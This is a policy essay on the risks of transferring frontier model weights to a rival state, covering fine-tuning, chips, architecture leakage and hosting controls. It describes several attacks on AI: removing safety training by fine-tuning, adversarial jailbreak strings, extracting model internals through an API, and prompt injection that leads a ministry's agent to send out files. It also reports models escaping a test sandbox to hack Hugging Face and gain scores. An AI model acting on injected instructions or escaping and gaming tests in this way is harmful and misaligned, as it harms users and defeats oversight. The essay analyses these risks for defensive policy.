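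Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that the real weakness is fine-tuning, which restricting weights does not prevent. Some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model through an online service without receiving its weights. Gomes cites a 2024 study by Xiangyu Qi and colleagues, who compromised the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed OpenAI model, with as few as ten examples and for less than $0.20. On this view, a leader that offers fine-tuning on a hosted model gives away much the same thing as one that hands over the weights.

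The objection is correct that safety training is no harder to remove from a hosted model than from a downloaded one, but a host has other controls. Most simply, the leader can decline to offer fine-tuning. If it does offer it, the training data pass through its own computers, so it can screen them, test the altered model before the recipient uses it, and reject the job. The filters around the model also stay in place.

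Screening would miss some harmful versions. Casper and colleagues list the detection of disguised harmful data as an unsolved problem, and a state's intelligence service would be good at disguising it. The host can still withdraw the versions that get through. In 2025, OpenAI went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that an April update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm.

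How much of this protection remains depends on the contract. A recipient may demand to fine-tune its hosted copy in private, without logs or filters. If the leader agrees, it keeps little besides the power to switch the model off. Gomes's objection is a good reason for the leader to limit fine-tuning rights, but not to hand over the weights.

### What if the rival already has a model without safeguards?

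Removing the safeguards from the leader's model gives the recipient nothing new if its own model is just as capable and already does as it is told. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested how far Chinese AI had advanced in hacking. Their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 attempted to write attack software and carry out offensive operations even with its safeguards in place.

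However, Kimi K3 was much less capable than the best American models. One test simulated a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack once in ten attempts. The most capable American models reached step 28.5 on average, and the two strongest finished six and seven times out of ten. A second test asked the models to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. The best American models achieved the most serious outcome, running any code they liked on the target machine, for 20 of the flaws on average, while Kimi K3 achieved it for none.

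UK AISI and CAISI tested the American models with their outer safeguards switched off, so the results are a fair guide to what a recipient could do with the weights once it had removed any remaining refusals. In July, a Chinese user of Kimi K3 could already attack a small, badly defended network without having to bypass any safeguards. The weights of a leading American model would have let that user break into much harder targets. The simulated network had no active defenders, so both kinds of model would do worse against a real one.

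This advantage may not last long. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, also from July, tested two earlier Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. It found them level with closed models released four to seven months earlier, a gap that was down from six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI cautions that it can't predict whether open models will match the large jump closed models made in April 2026. It also cautions that the study covers only hacking. In biology or weapons design, a rival might be further behind or hardly behind at all.

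Moonshot has since changed course. In October it said it had removed hacking-related data from the training of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, because it did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports. The company evidently chose to leave the ability out rather than rely on refusals to contain it. Published Chinese models are therefore a poorer guide to what the Chinese government could use, since a developer could train a separate version for the state with the data left in. A leader trying to work out how much protection its safeguards still provide would need to know about any such version, and tests of published models can't reveal it.

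## How far can the recipient improve the model with its own computers?

A recipient that holds the weights starts from the leader's finished model. It can use all its own computing power to train the model further, or have the model do AI research and build better models with the results. Both routes need chips, and China has far fewer than the United States. Researchers also disagree about how much a finished model can gain from further training.

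### What the recipient saves

Suppose the leader's model took 10 units of computing to train, and the recipient can spare 2 units a year. With the same methods, the recipient would need five years to build an equal model. If the leader hands over the weights, the recipient can add 2 units to the original 10 and have a model with 12 units of training after one year, instead of the six years it would need alone.

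This overstates the saving, because methods improve. If each unit of computing achieves twice as much every year, the recipient's computing equals 2 of today's units in the first year, 4 in the second and 8 in the third, so the recipient matches the leader's model after two and a half years instead of five. That is still a long time in AI. How much the transfer reduces the leader's safety margin also depends on what the leader trains in the meantime.

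A unit of later training also isn't equivalent to a unit of the original training. If the recipient focuses on one skill, later training may improve that skill far more than the same amount of general training would. But further training normally leaves the size of the network unchanged, so a recipient that wants a larger model may have to start again.

### An American company extends a Chinese model

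The best-documented case of a company extending a foreign rival's model is that of Cursor, an American maker of programming software. In March 2026 it released Composer 2, a model that writes and edits code. Cursor had started from Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot had published in January, but its launch announcement didn't mention this. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Cursor confirmed it after users spotted references to Kimi. In a message that Willison (2026) reproduces, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that it had access to the model through Fireworks AI, a hosting firm, under an authorised commercial partnership.

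The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by Cursor's research team, describes two stages of work. The first was continued pre-training, mostly on computer code. To check that this was worth doing, the team gave three copies of a smaller Qwen model different amounts of continued pre-training, then applied the same reinforcement learning to each. The versions that had become better at predicting code also earned higher rewards after reinforcement learning.

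Cursor then applied reinforcement learning to the large model. Composer made several attempts at each programming task in simulated sessions of Cursor's software, with the same tools that customers' models use. Cursor rewarded correct code, and gave smaller rewards for clear communication and for finishing easy tasks quickly.

For the next version, Composer 2.5, Cursor started again from the same Kimi K2.5 weights and largely repeated the training process. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, Cursor used 25 times as many artificial tasks and gave the model written hints when it chose the wrong tool. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model completed.

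| Test | Kimi K2.5, tested by Cursor | Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's figure | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | – | 61.3 | – |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 | 79.8 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 | 69.3 |

The largest gain came on CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' work. Cursor ran all three tests on Kimi inside its own software, which Composer had been trained to use but Kimi had not, so the low scores in the first column partly reflect unfamiliar tools. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of real bug-fixing problems, Composer 2 scored less than a point above the figure Moonshot reported for Kimi. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the gain is about 11 points even against Moonshot's figure. Composer 2.5 scored clearly higher than Kimi on both public tests.

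Composer 2.5 also came close to the best models of its time in outside testing. It scored 63 on a coding index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, behind Claude Opus 4.7 at 67 and GPT-5.5 at 65, and cost about a tenth as much per task as Opus at its highest setting. So Cursor, which did not build the original model, took it close to the frontier in programming. Cursor specialised the model entirely in that field, and these scores don't show that it improved at anything else.

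Cursor also did much more training than Moonshot had. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said that only about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 went into the base model, which would mean Cursor used about three times as much as Moonshot. *Composer*, the product's web page, puts Cursor's share for version 2.5 at 85%, or nearly six times as much as the base. Robinson had a reason to stress Cursor's contribution, because he was answering complaints that the company had hidden its use of Kimi, but nobody has published a rival figure.

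These proportions limit how much a leading state can learn from the case. In the example above, the recipient's own work would make up 2 of 12 units after a year, or 17%. To reach Composer 2's proportion, the recipient would have to add 30 units, which would take 15 years at the same rate. Cursor could outspend the developer of the model it was extending, but a rival short of chips could not outspend the developer of a frontier model. It could still concentrate its chips on a field such as hacking.

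Cursor, which SpaceX has bought and renamed Grok Build, has moved on from extending Kimi to training a much larger model from scratch, with ten times as much total computing. Now that it has the chips, it evidently expects more from a new model than from extending Kimi a third time.

### Does later training add abilities or only reliability?

Before handing over the weights, the leader needs to know whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities or only makes a model do reliably what it could already do occasionally. If the training only improves reliability, the leader can estimate the limits of an improved copy by giving its own model each dangerous task hundreds of times and checking whether the model ever succeeds. If the training creates new abilities, that test will miss them.

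Researchers study this by comparing a model's accuracy and coverage before and after the training. Accuracy is how often the model succeeds on a single attempt. Coverage is the share of tasks it solves at least once in many attempts. If accuracy rises but coverage does not, the training has probably only taught the model to choose good solutions it could already find.

*Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 base models, with roughly 3 to 35 billion weights, with their developers' finished versions. The three tests involved using tools over several steps, for example to find and buy a product in a simulated online shop. The finished models were usually better on a single attempt, but the base models often overtook them as the number of attempts grew. In the shop test, the base version of Google's Gemma 4 31B solved more than 85% of tasks at least once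 in 128 attempts, against 56% for the finished version. Training raised the share of tasks the model always solved from zero to 26%, but also raised the share it never solved from 12% to 44%.

Oh and colleagues call this loss a sharpening tax. To calculate it, they take the average gap between a model's coverage at the full number of attempts and its coverage at each smaller number, then divide by the model's failure rate on a single attempt. The tax is the base model's result minus the finished model's. At 128 attempts, it was positive in 36 of 42 combinations of model and test. The formula measures how much a model gains from extra attempts, so the tax can be positive even when the finished model solves more tasks overall. For the main comparison, Oh and colleagues switched off the finished models' extended reasoning, which a real user would probably leave on.

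Cursor, by contrast, found that Composer 2's accuracy and its best result over several attempts both rose throughout reinforcement learning. Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, takes this as a sign that the model was learning new solutions as well as favouring known ones. The evidence comes from Cursor's own tests, and with more attempts the model might have reached the same solutions before this training. But Cursor was training a much larger model for one kind of work, whereas Oh and colleagues mostly compared models trained for many uses at once.

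The mathematics of reinforcement learning gives a reason to expect a barrier. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the model gets a reward only if its whole answer is right, so it learns nothing from a task on which it never succeeds. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) shows, for a simplified type of model, that if the base model gives the right answer with probability α, the number of attempts that training needs grows in proportion to 1/α. That is manageable when α is one in a hundred. But if an answer takes 20 steps with 10 options at each, and the model does no better than guessing, α is one in 10<sup>20</sup>, and no computer could make enough attempts.

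The barrier mostly disappears if something checks each step instead of only the final answer, because the model can then find the right option for one step before going on to the next. In the example, the required number of attempts falls from roughly 10<sup>20</sup> to roughly 20 × 10 = 200, leaving aside factors that depend on how hard the right options are to tell apart. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove their results for models in which training adjusts only a final, linear layer and each question has one right answer, so the numbers do not carry over to a frontier model. Training a frontier model probably still depends on finding some success to reward.

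Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, tested that dependence directly on three small models. In each problem, the model had to apply two operations to a five-digit string in a sequence of two to four steps. One operation moved the first digit to the end, and the other added three to the first digit. Qu taught the models both operations separately but never showed them a combination. The models then performed each operation almost perfectly, but none solved any of the 150 combined problems in 64 attempts at each.

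Reinforcement learning did not improve two of the three models. The third, Gemma 3 1B, went from zero to 48% accuracy. Qu found in its training records that, before reinforcement learning, it could solve 6 of the 2,000 practice problems at least once in 64 attempts. Those few successes were apparently enough for reinforcement learning to build on. Worked examples had a similar effect. After 100 examples of combined problems, Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B solved 6% of the test problems on a single attempt. Reinforcement learning then raised this to 45%, and raised the share solved at least once in 64 attempts from 18% to 48%.

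These experiments used tiny models and an artificial task, but they offer a way to reconcile the other findings. Reinforcement learning can extend what a model does if the model already succeeds sometimes, or if someone first shows it how. Otherwise, the training has no successes to reinforce. A stronger model occasionally succeeds at more things, so a frontier model's weights are a more valuable starting point for this training than an ordinary model's.

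A state could also get past the barrier in ways that the leader's tests would not reveal. It could write worked examples from its own secret weapons or intelligence work, or use continued pre-training to add knowledge that the leader had left out. Software can check many of the steps in programming, mathematics and hacking, but checking a step in biology may take weeks in a laboratory. If the leader's model fails at a dangerous task in a thousand attempts, this is therefore better evidence of what a careless recipient could do with it than of what a government with its own experts could do.

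A gain in reliability could make a model much more dangerous, even if it learned no new skills. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on a simulated attack of 32 steps. If we assume for simplicity that one failed step ends such an attack, a model that completes each step 90% of the time finishes the whole attack about 3% of the time. At 99% per step, it finishes about 72% of the time.

### Putting the model to work on AI research

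The recipient can also use the model for AI research: writing training code, designing experiments, making practice tasks and looking for ways to get more from each chip. This research could help the recipient build a larger model of its own, which further training of the copy would not do. In the earlier example, if the research made training 1.5 times as efficient, the recipient's 2 units a year would do the work of 3.

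Leading companies already use their models this way. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Claude's judgement also seems to have improved. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal experiment that compared Claude's choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real projects. Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

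METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure how much AI is speeding up progress. Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, interviewing employees and reviewing internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) sets out the results. METR thinks Anthropic's models are probably improving about twice as fast on tasks with a clear goal as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If so, progress without AI's help would be about 1.2 times as fast as before.

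The uncertainty is large. When METR included models from all developers in the analysis, the estimate fell from 1.9 times to 1.4. The calculation from Anthropic's models alone may have understated those models' earlier scores, or Anthropic may tune its models to such tests less than other developers do. Readers also can't check most of the evidence. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

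That reason suggests that some of the speed-up at Anthropic comes from methods that a competitor could use but does not yet have, as well as from the model itself. When Claude leads a project at Anthropic, it works with the company's training code, records of earlier experiments, internal tests and large stock of chips, and experienced researchers supervise it. None of this is in the weights file. A recipient would have to connect the model to its own code and laboratories, and would probably get a smaller speed-up than Anthropic does, at least at first.

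The recipient could make some of these gains with little help from the leader. A capable coding model could adapt training software to Huawei's chips, find faults in that software, and prepare practice tasks for the next model. Cursor used earlier versions of its Composer model to set up and check the simulated computers on which it trained later ones. It has also trained Composer on customers' reactions, releasing an improved version several times a day. A government could do the same with the reactions of thousands of officials.

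Other gains need computing on the leader's scale. A new training method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, and the recipient can find out only by training a large one. Suppose a research project spends half its time on human work and half waiting for experiments to run. If the model makes the human work ten times faster, the project takes 55% as long, so progress is about 1.8 times as fast. If experiments take up 80% of the time because chips are scarce, the same model makes progress only about 1.2 times as fast. Running the model also uses chips, so every extra copy that does research leaves fewer chips for experiments.

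A leader could give away this kind of help before knowing how strong it is. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

### How many chips does the recipient have?

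American export controls keep Nvidia's best chips from China, so a Chinese recipient would depend heavily on Huawei. Cottier and Bye (2026) examined one of the country's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia, in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, a study for the research group Epoch AI. They used satellite images of the cooling equipment to work out how much power the buildings could use, and combined this with estimates of Huawei's sales to judge which chips were inside. They estimated that the site held about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Together these match about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a plausible range from 36,000 to 141,000.

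That is about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. A training run that takes a month on all of Colossus 2 would take about 14 months at Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will grow to the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028, about an eighth of Colossus 2's current capacity.

The 7% figure compares only two sites, Horinger in China and Colossus 2 in the United States. Cottier and Bye estimate that Horinger holds only 11% of the 910C chips Huawei has sold. By the end of March 2026, Huawei had sold 907,000 of them, equal to roughly 690,000 H100s, along with 600,000 of the 910B. At least two other Chinese sites are probably as large as Horinger, and Chinese companies also use Nvidia chips, both at home and in rented data centres abroad. Colossus 2 is also one of many American sites.

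Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia, because it makes fewer chips and each one does less. This compares two companies rather than two countries, since Nvidia sells worldwide and other American companies also design their own chips. But it suggests that Huawei will not close the gap soon. Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its whole domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

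Whether these chips are enough depends on the size of the model the recipient wants to extend. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 on about 30 trillion tokens (word fragments), and about 32 billion of the model's weights are active for each one. By the usual rule of six operations per active weight per token, this took about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Cursor contributed roughly three times as much computation to Composer 2. Horinger could do that much in about a week if its chips ran at a little over a third of their theoretical speed. Cursor wrote its training software for Nvidia's newest chips, and Huawei's chips might run much less efficiently, but even at a third of the assumed speed the work would take three weeks.

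Frontier models need far more computing. The American export rule of January 2025 set its threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations. For a model that took that many, adding three times as much computing again would take Horinger about four months. For a model that took ten times as many, it would take more than three years. All the 910C chips that Huawei had sold by March 2026 could together do the larger job in four or five months, but they belong to many owners who already use them for other work.

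A government could take over some of those chips and use them without gathering them all in one place. Much of the computing in reinforcement learning goes to the model's practice attempts, which can run far from the main training site. Cursor ran Composer 2's attempts on separate clusters in the United States and Europe. After each training step, it sent them only the changes to the weights, a few gigabytes for a model with a trillion weights. A recipient with many medium-sized data centres could do the same. It would probably get the most from them by training the leader's model for one or two fields, as Cursor did with programming.

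## What could the recipient learn about how the model was built?

Knowing how the leader built its model would help the recipient with every model it trains afterwards, whereas anything the recipient adds to the leader's model goes out of date with that model. The weights and the code that runs them reveal almost all of the model's design. They also contain some clues about the fine-tuning data, but reveal very little about the experiments that led the leader to its methods.

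### What the file shows directly

A weights file is divided into named tables of numbers, called tensors, which anyone who opens the file can count and measure. Kimi K3 shows how much this reveals. According to its developer, Moonshot AI, the model has 93 layers, each with an attention mechanism that lets it use earlier parts of the text. In 69 layers, the mechanism needs little computation and keeps a running summary of fixed size. In the other 24, it draws on all the earlier text. All but one of the layers also contain 896 "experts" each, small networks of which the model uses only 16 for any one token.

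An engineer could work out much of this without Moonshot's help. *Kimi-K3-W4AFP8*, a converted copy of the model on the Hugging Face website, includes a count of all 249,694 weight tensors, of which 247,296 belong to these experts (896 experts × 92 layers × 3 tensors each). The count also shows that Moonshot stored only these experts at four bits per weight and kept the rest at higher precision.

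The shapes of the tensors leave out some details of the model's design, such as which formula the model applies between one tensor and the next. Those details are in the code, and an engineer with only the weights file would have to guess at them. But a recipient that bargains for a usable copy will insist on the code or on instructions for writing it.

Without the configuration file, outsiders may not know even a model's basic layout. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) compares how models divide their layers between the two kinds of attention. It takes Kimi K3's ratio, 24 out of 93, from the configuration file that Moonshot released with the weights. It lists the layout of another model, which has 2.4 trillion weights, as undisclosed because the developer had only previewed that model.

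Developers readily reuse a design once they can see it. Three models in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models, copy the number of layers, the width and the attention settings of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* shows that Chinese laboratories also reuse each other's designs. In K3.1 Pro, Moonshot replaced the 24 full-attention layers with a method from DeepSeek, and Z.AI's GLM-5.3-Flash uses Moonshot's efficient attention method. These companies also publish papers, so the weights alone might not have been enough to reproduce the designs.

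A good design can save a lot of computing. Moonshot AI estimates that Kimi K3 uses computing about 2.5 times as efficiently as Kimi K2, and credits the new architecture together with "refined training and data recipes". *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, reports that the computing needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a 2.5-fold gain equals between ten and eleven months of progress. The architecture alone must be worth less, because the recipes also contributed and they aren't in the weights file.

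How much the recipient gains also depends on what it already knows. Raschka describes Kimi K3 as essentially a scaled-up version of Kimi Linear, a much smaller model that Moonshot had released the year before, so other laboratories learned little from its design. A leader's closed model probably contains ideas that nobody has published. The recipient could also learn which ideas worked at full scale, which it would struggle to find out on its own if it were short of chips. Suppose the leader tried 20 designs, using 0.1 units of computing for each. The recipient in the earlier example, with 2 units a year, would need a whole year's computing to repeat the search, but it could copy the best design without repeating it.

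### Traces of the training data

Training on a document pushes the weights in a particular direction. Someone who has a model from both before and after fine-tuning can therefore look for documents that would have pushed it the way it went. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, turned this into a method for choosing substitute training data. In simplified form, each document gets a score:

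score = push from the document · (fine-tuned weights − base weights).

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results, so the score is high when the push and the actual change point the same way. The method picks documents one at a time so that their combined push points in the direction of the actual change. Just taking the highest-scoring documents works badly because they tend to resemble one another.

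To test the method, Morris and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 medium, a 2019 OpenAI model with 355 million weights, to sort texts into categories. They treated the training data as secret and used the method to select 1,000 of 10,000 Wikipedia passages. The fine-tuned model labelled these passages, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of GPT-2 on the labelled passages. The table shows the percentage of test items each copy sorted correctly.

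| Task | Random passages | Selected passages | Real training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (4 categories) | 66 | 80 | 88 |
| Encyclopedia topics (14 categories) | 40 | 60 | 88 |
| Film reviews (2 categories) | 55 | 64 | 81 |

The method always beat random choice, but it came close to the real data only on news. It did better with Llama 3.2 3B, which the researchers had fine-tuned to predict text from web documents. In that test, perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, was 3.3 with random documents, 2.3 with selected ones and 2.0 with the real data.

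The selected documents were hardly more similar to the real ones than random documents were, so the method found useful substitutes rather than the secret data. Substitutes might be enough for a state that wanted to teach the same skill to a new model of its own, but it would probably be simpler to have the leader's model write the training examples, a form of distillation.

A developer's choice of how much code, science or ordinary web text to train on is valuable know-how. In *WARP*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tried to recover such proportions from a model's weights. They fine-tuned two small models, BERT and GPT-2, on 40 different mixtures from each of four collections of text, then estimated the mixtures from the weights before and after training. To approximate the steps in between, they blended the two sets of weights in varying ratios. At each blend, they measured how strongly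 sample texts from each category would push the model towards its final weights.

The best estimates of each category's share were off by an average of 4.6 percentage points for BERT and 10.4 for GPT-2, compared with 15.4 for assuming equal shares. With GPT-2, a category that made up 40% of the data might be estimated at 30% or 50%. A simpler method, which only checks how much better the fine-tuned model predicts each sample text than the original does, had errors of 6.3 points for BERT and 14.1 for GPT-2. It needs only the probabilities that the two models give to the text, not their weights. Huang and colleagues could therefore have learned most of what they did about BERT's data without looking inside the model.

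These studies tested conditions very different from those a recipient of frontier model weights would face. Kimi K3 has more than 20,000 times as many weights as the BERT and GPT-2 models in the second study. Huang and colleagues assumed that the investigator knew which collection the data came from, and their best method required training further models on known mixtures. They leave open whether the approach works on large models that go through several stages of training. Neither study tried to reconstruct pre-training data, which for a frontier model runs to trillions of words.

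Both methods also need the base model, which the leader could leave out of the deal. That protection weakens if the leader later provides an update made by fine-tuning the model it first handed over, because the recipient could compare the two versions to look for what the leader added. Yet the leader may have to promise such updates to keep any influence over the recipient.

### What the weights leave out

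Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define algorithmic insights as the new techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. These include ways to clean data, train models and run a finished model cheaply. They exist in code, documents, messages and people's heads, and an engineer can pass some on in a short conversation.

Much of this remains unexplained even for Kimi K3, whose weights are public. NVIDIA (2026), which offers the model on its own servers, lists the size of its training data and the methods of collecting and labelling it as "Undisclosed". Outsiders know a good deal about how Moonshot trained the model, mainly because the company chose to publish it. According to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, in the newsletter codepointer, Moonshot released a 47-page technical report and separate code. These cover the software that keeps the chips busy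 and the 51 million sandboxes (isolated simulated computers) used in reinforcement learning. A leader could hand over its weights without such a report.

Failed experiments are even harder to learn about from the weights, because they were usually run on other models. The final weights may show the design the leader chose, but not which alternatives it rejected or why. Without that knowledge, a recipient that wants to adapt the design to Huawei's chips couldn't tell which features matter and which are accidental.

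Brass-Gershovich and colleagues distinguish weights, which provide an immediate capability, from insights, which can improve one generation of models after another. They consider some insights more valuable strategically than any single model, provided the holder has the computing, data and engineers to use them. They cite DeepSeek, which matched leading American models on several tests with about a tenth of the computing, partly through better algorithms. A rival short of chips would particularly want such insights, so a leader that gives away only the weights keeps an important asset.

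Dave Banerjee similarly argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that stolen weights reveal the architecture "but not much else". He adds that a thief able to take the weights has probably taken many of the company's secrets too. Theft is therefore a poor guide to a negotiated transfer, in which the leader can hold back its training code and internal documents.

Neither source settles how little the weights reveal. Banerjee describes his essay as hastily written and offers no experiments. The RAND study is more careful, but it is about how to protect insights. It drew on consultations with 20 experts and included no attempt to extract anything from a model. It also notes that access to weights can reveal some of the innovations behind them. The case that weights reveal little is strongest for failed experiments and staff know-how, which leave little or no trace in the file. It is weaker for fine-tuning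 methods, because the published attempts to infer them come from small academic teams, and a state could put hundreds of specialists on the problem.

Banerjee allows one important exception. If a company has trained a model on its own internal documents, the recipient might get the company's secrets by asking the model. Companies now use their models for much of their own research, and the records of that work would make useful training data, though a reader commenting on the essay doubts that current models contain such material. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues place controls on using insights as training data at the second of their five security levels, among measures that most companies could adopt quickly. A leader considering a transfer would need to check what the model had learned about the company that built it, and perhaps train a separate version without that information.

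The recipient could learn more from the handover than from the file itself. Its engineers would have questions about installing the model, adapting it to their chips and fixing faults, and the leader's engineers would be tempted to explain why they had built it that way. The experts in the RAND study worried most about people giving away insights, either to spies who recruit them or in casual conversation. A leader that wants to hand over only the model would have to limit this technical help.

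### What direct access adds to watching outputs

A user of a hosted model can already learn something about its design. At each step, a language model calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary (about 160,000 in Kimi K3) and uses the scores to pick one. Some APIs have let users see a few of these scores as probabilities. In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used that information to work out the width of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. They also recovered the entire final layer of two older OpenAI models for less than $20.

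The attack worked because a model calculates its many scores from a much smaller set of internal numbers. If that set has 7,168 numbers, as Kimi K3's apparently does, the lists of 160,000 scores can vary in only 7,168 independent ways. An attacker who collects enough lists can measure this limit, which is the model's width. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response. A host can close such gaps as researchers find them, but someone who holds the weights can see every score and doesn't need the attack.

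The holder can also record the model's activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer as it works. Researchers can compare the activations for requests the model answers with those for requests it refuses, and look for where they differ. They can then change those numbers and see whether the response changes. Someone who sees only the finished text cannot run this kind of experiment.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Kimi K3 returns this text to the user, but some closed developers show only a summary, partly because the full text would help competitors train their own models. A recipient with the weights could run the model and read the full text.

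The recipient can also ask the model as many questions as its own chips allow. If it used an API instead, the host would notice ten million systematic questions and could stop them. The money saved by not using the API would matter little to a state, since ten million answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost $150,000 at Moonshot's launch price of $15 per million output tokens.

### Weaknesses in the leader's other models

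The recipient could use the same access to look for attacks on models it doesn't have. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that open weights may help people find vulnerabilities in similar closed models that would be harder to find by running the closed models alone. With the weights, an attacker can calculate which small change to a prompt makes a forbidden answer more likely, make that change, and repeat this thousands of times.

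In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used this method on open models, including Vicuna, to find strings of apparent nonsense that made the models comply with harmful requests. Many of the strings also worked on models whose weights the researchers had never seen. They worked much more often on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 than on Anthropic's Claude 2, where only about 2% succeeded. The researchers suggested that the strings may have worked better on OpenAI's models because Vicuna was trained on conversations with ChatGPT.

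The leader's own models are likely to be much more closely related than that, because a company often builds several from the same base with the same safety training. Handing over Claude Fable 5, for example, would also have given the recipient Mythos 5, which has the same weights.

For a rival state, the most useful weakness may be one that lets it manipulate the leader's AI agents. Suppose a ministry uses an agent to read documents and send messages. An attacker could hide instructions in a document to make the agent send files to the wrong address. The recipient could test thousands of versions of those instructions in private, on a closely related model running on its own servers, and use only the one that worked best. The ministry would not see the failed attempts, which might have warned it.

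Filters and access limits around the ministry's agent would still stop some attacks, and the recipient can't practise against these defences unless it knows how they work. The leader also has its own weights and can search for the same weaknesses first. But it has to find and fix most of them, while the recipient needs only one that still works. The recipient would also have a reason not to disclose the weaknesses it finds.

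The leader could reduce this risk by moving its ministries to newer models before the transfer. This would help less if the new models were built with the same data and methods as the old ones, since they may share weaknesses. A model built separately from the start would be safer, but the leader would have to pay for a second frontier model.

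## What could the recipient do with a model that no one else can observe?

A recipient that runs the weights on its own machines could use them for hacking, surveillance or weapons research, and the leader would probably learn of it only from the results. Chip supply limits how widely the recipient can use the model, but a small secret unit needs only one or two servers. If the leader hosted the model instead, it would still not see all of this work, because a rival that expects the leader to read its requests will do its most secret work elsewhere, though with a weaker model.

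### What a host can do

Besides checking, limiting and blocking its customers, a company that hosts a model can do several other things that it can't do with a copy it has handed over:

- Keep requests and replies, and search them later for misuse that nobody noticed at the time.
- Cap a customer's use even if the contract forbids the host to read the requests, because the host decides how many chips to set aside.
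- Repair a faulty safeguard for every user at once. After a release of weights, as Tse and colleagues note, a fix works only if the people running the copies choose to install it.
- Notice accidents, such as an AI agent breaking into an outside system, and warn the people affected.

Tse and colleagues also point out that a host can add hidden marks to a model's text and images, which help investigators trace forgeries. Someone with a local copy can leave the marks out.

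The victim of an AI accident may not know where the attack came from unless the developer discloses it. *Washington Wants To Limit Chinese AI Models* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that in July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for information that would raise their scores on a hacking test. OpenAI disclosed the breach, helped to investigate it and paused part of its testing. A military laboratory that had the same accident with a transferred model would have strong reasons to keep quiet, especially if the victim were in the leading state. The case also gives some support to uncontrolled copies, because Hugging Face used an open-weight Chinese model, GLM-5.2, to investigate and contain the attack.

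### What providers caught and what they missed

The most serious known case from 2025 was an espionage campaign. Anthropic reported that November that hackers had used its programming tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic was highly confident that they worked for the Chinese state. The hackers split the attack into small, harmless-looking tasks and told Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a security firm. By Anthropic's estimate, Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. The company noticed suspicious activity in mid-September, spent about ten days mapping the campaign, closed the accounts it found and warned the victims. By then the hackers had got into a few of their targets.

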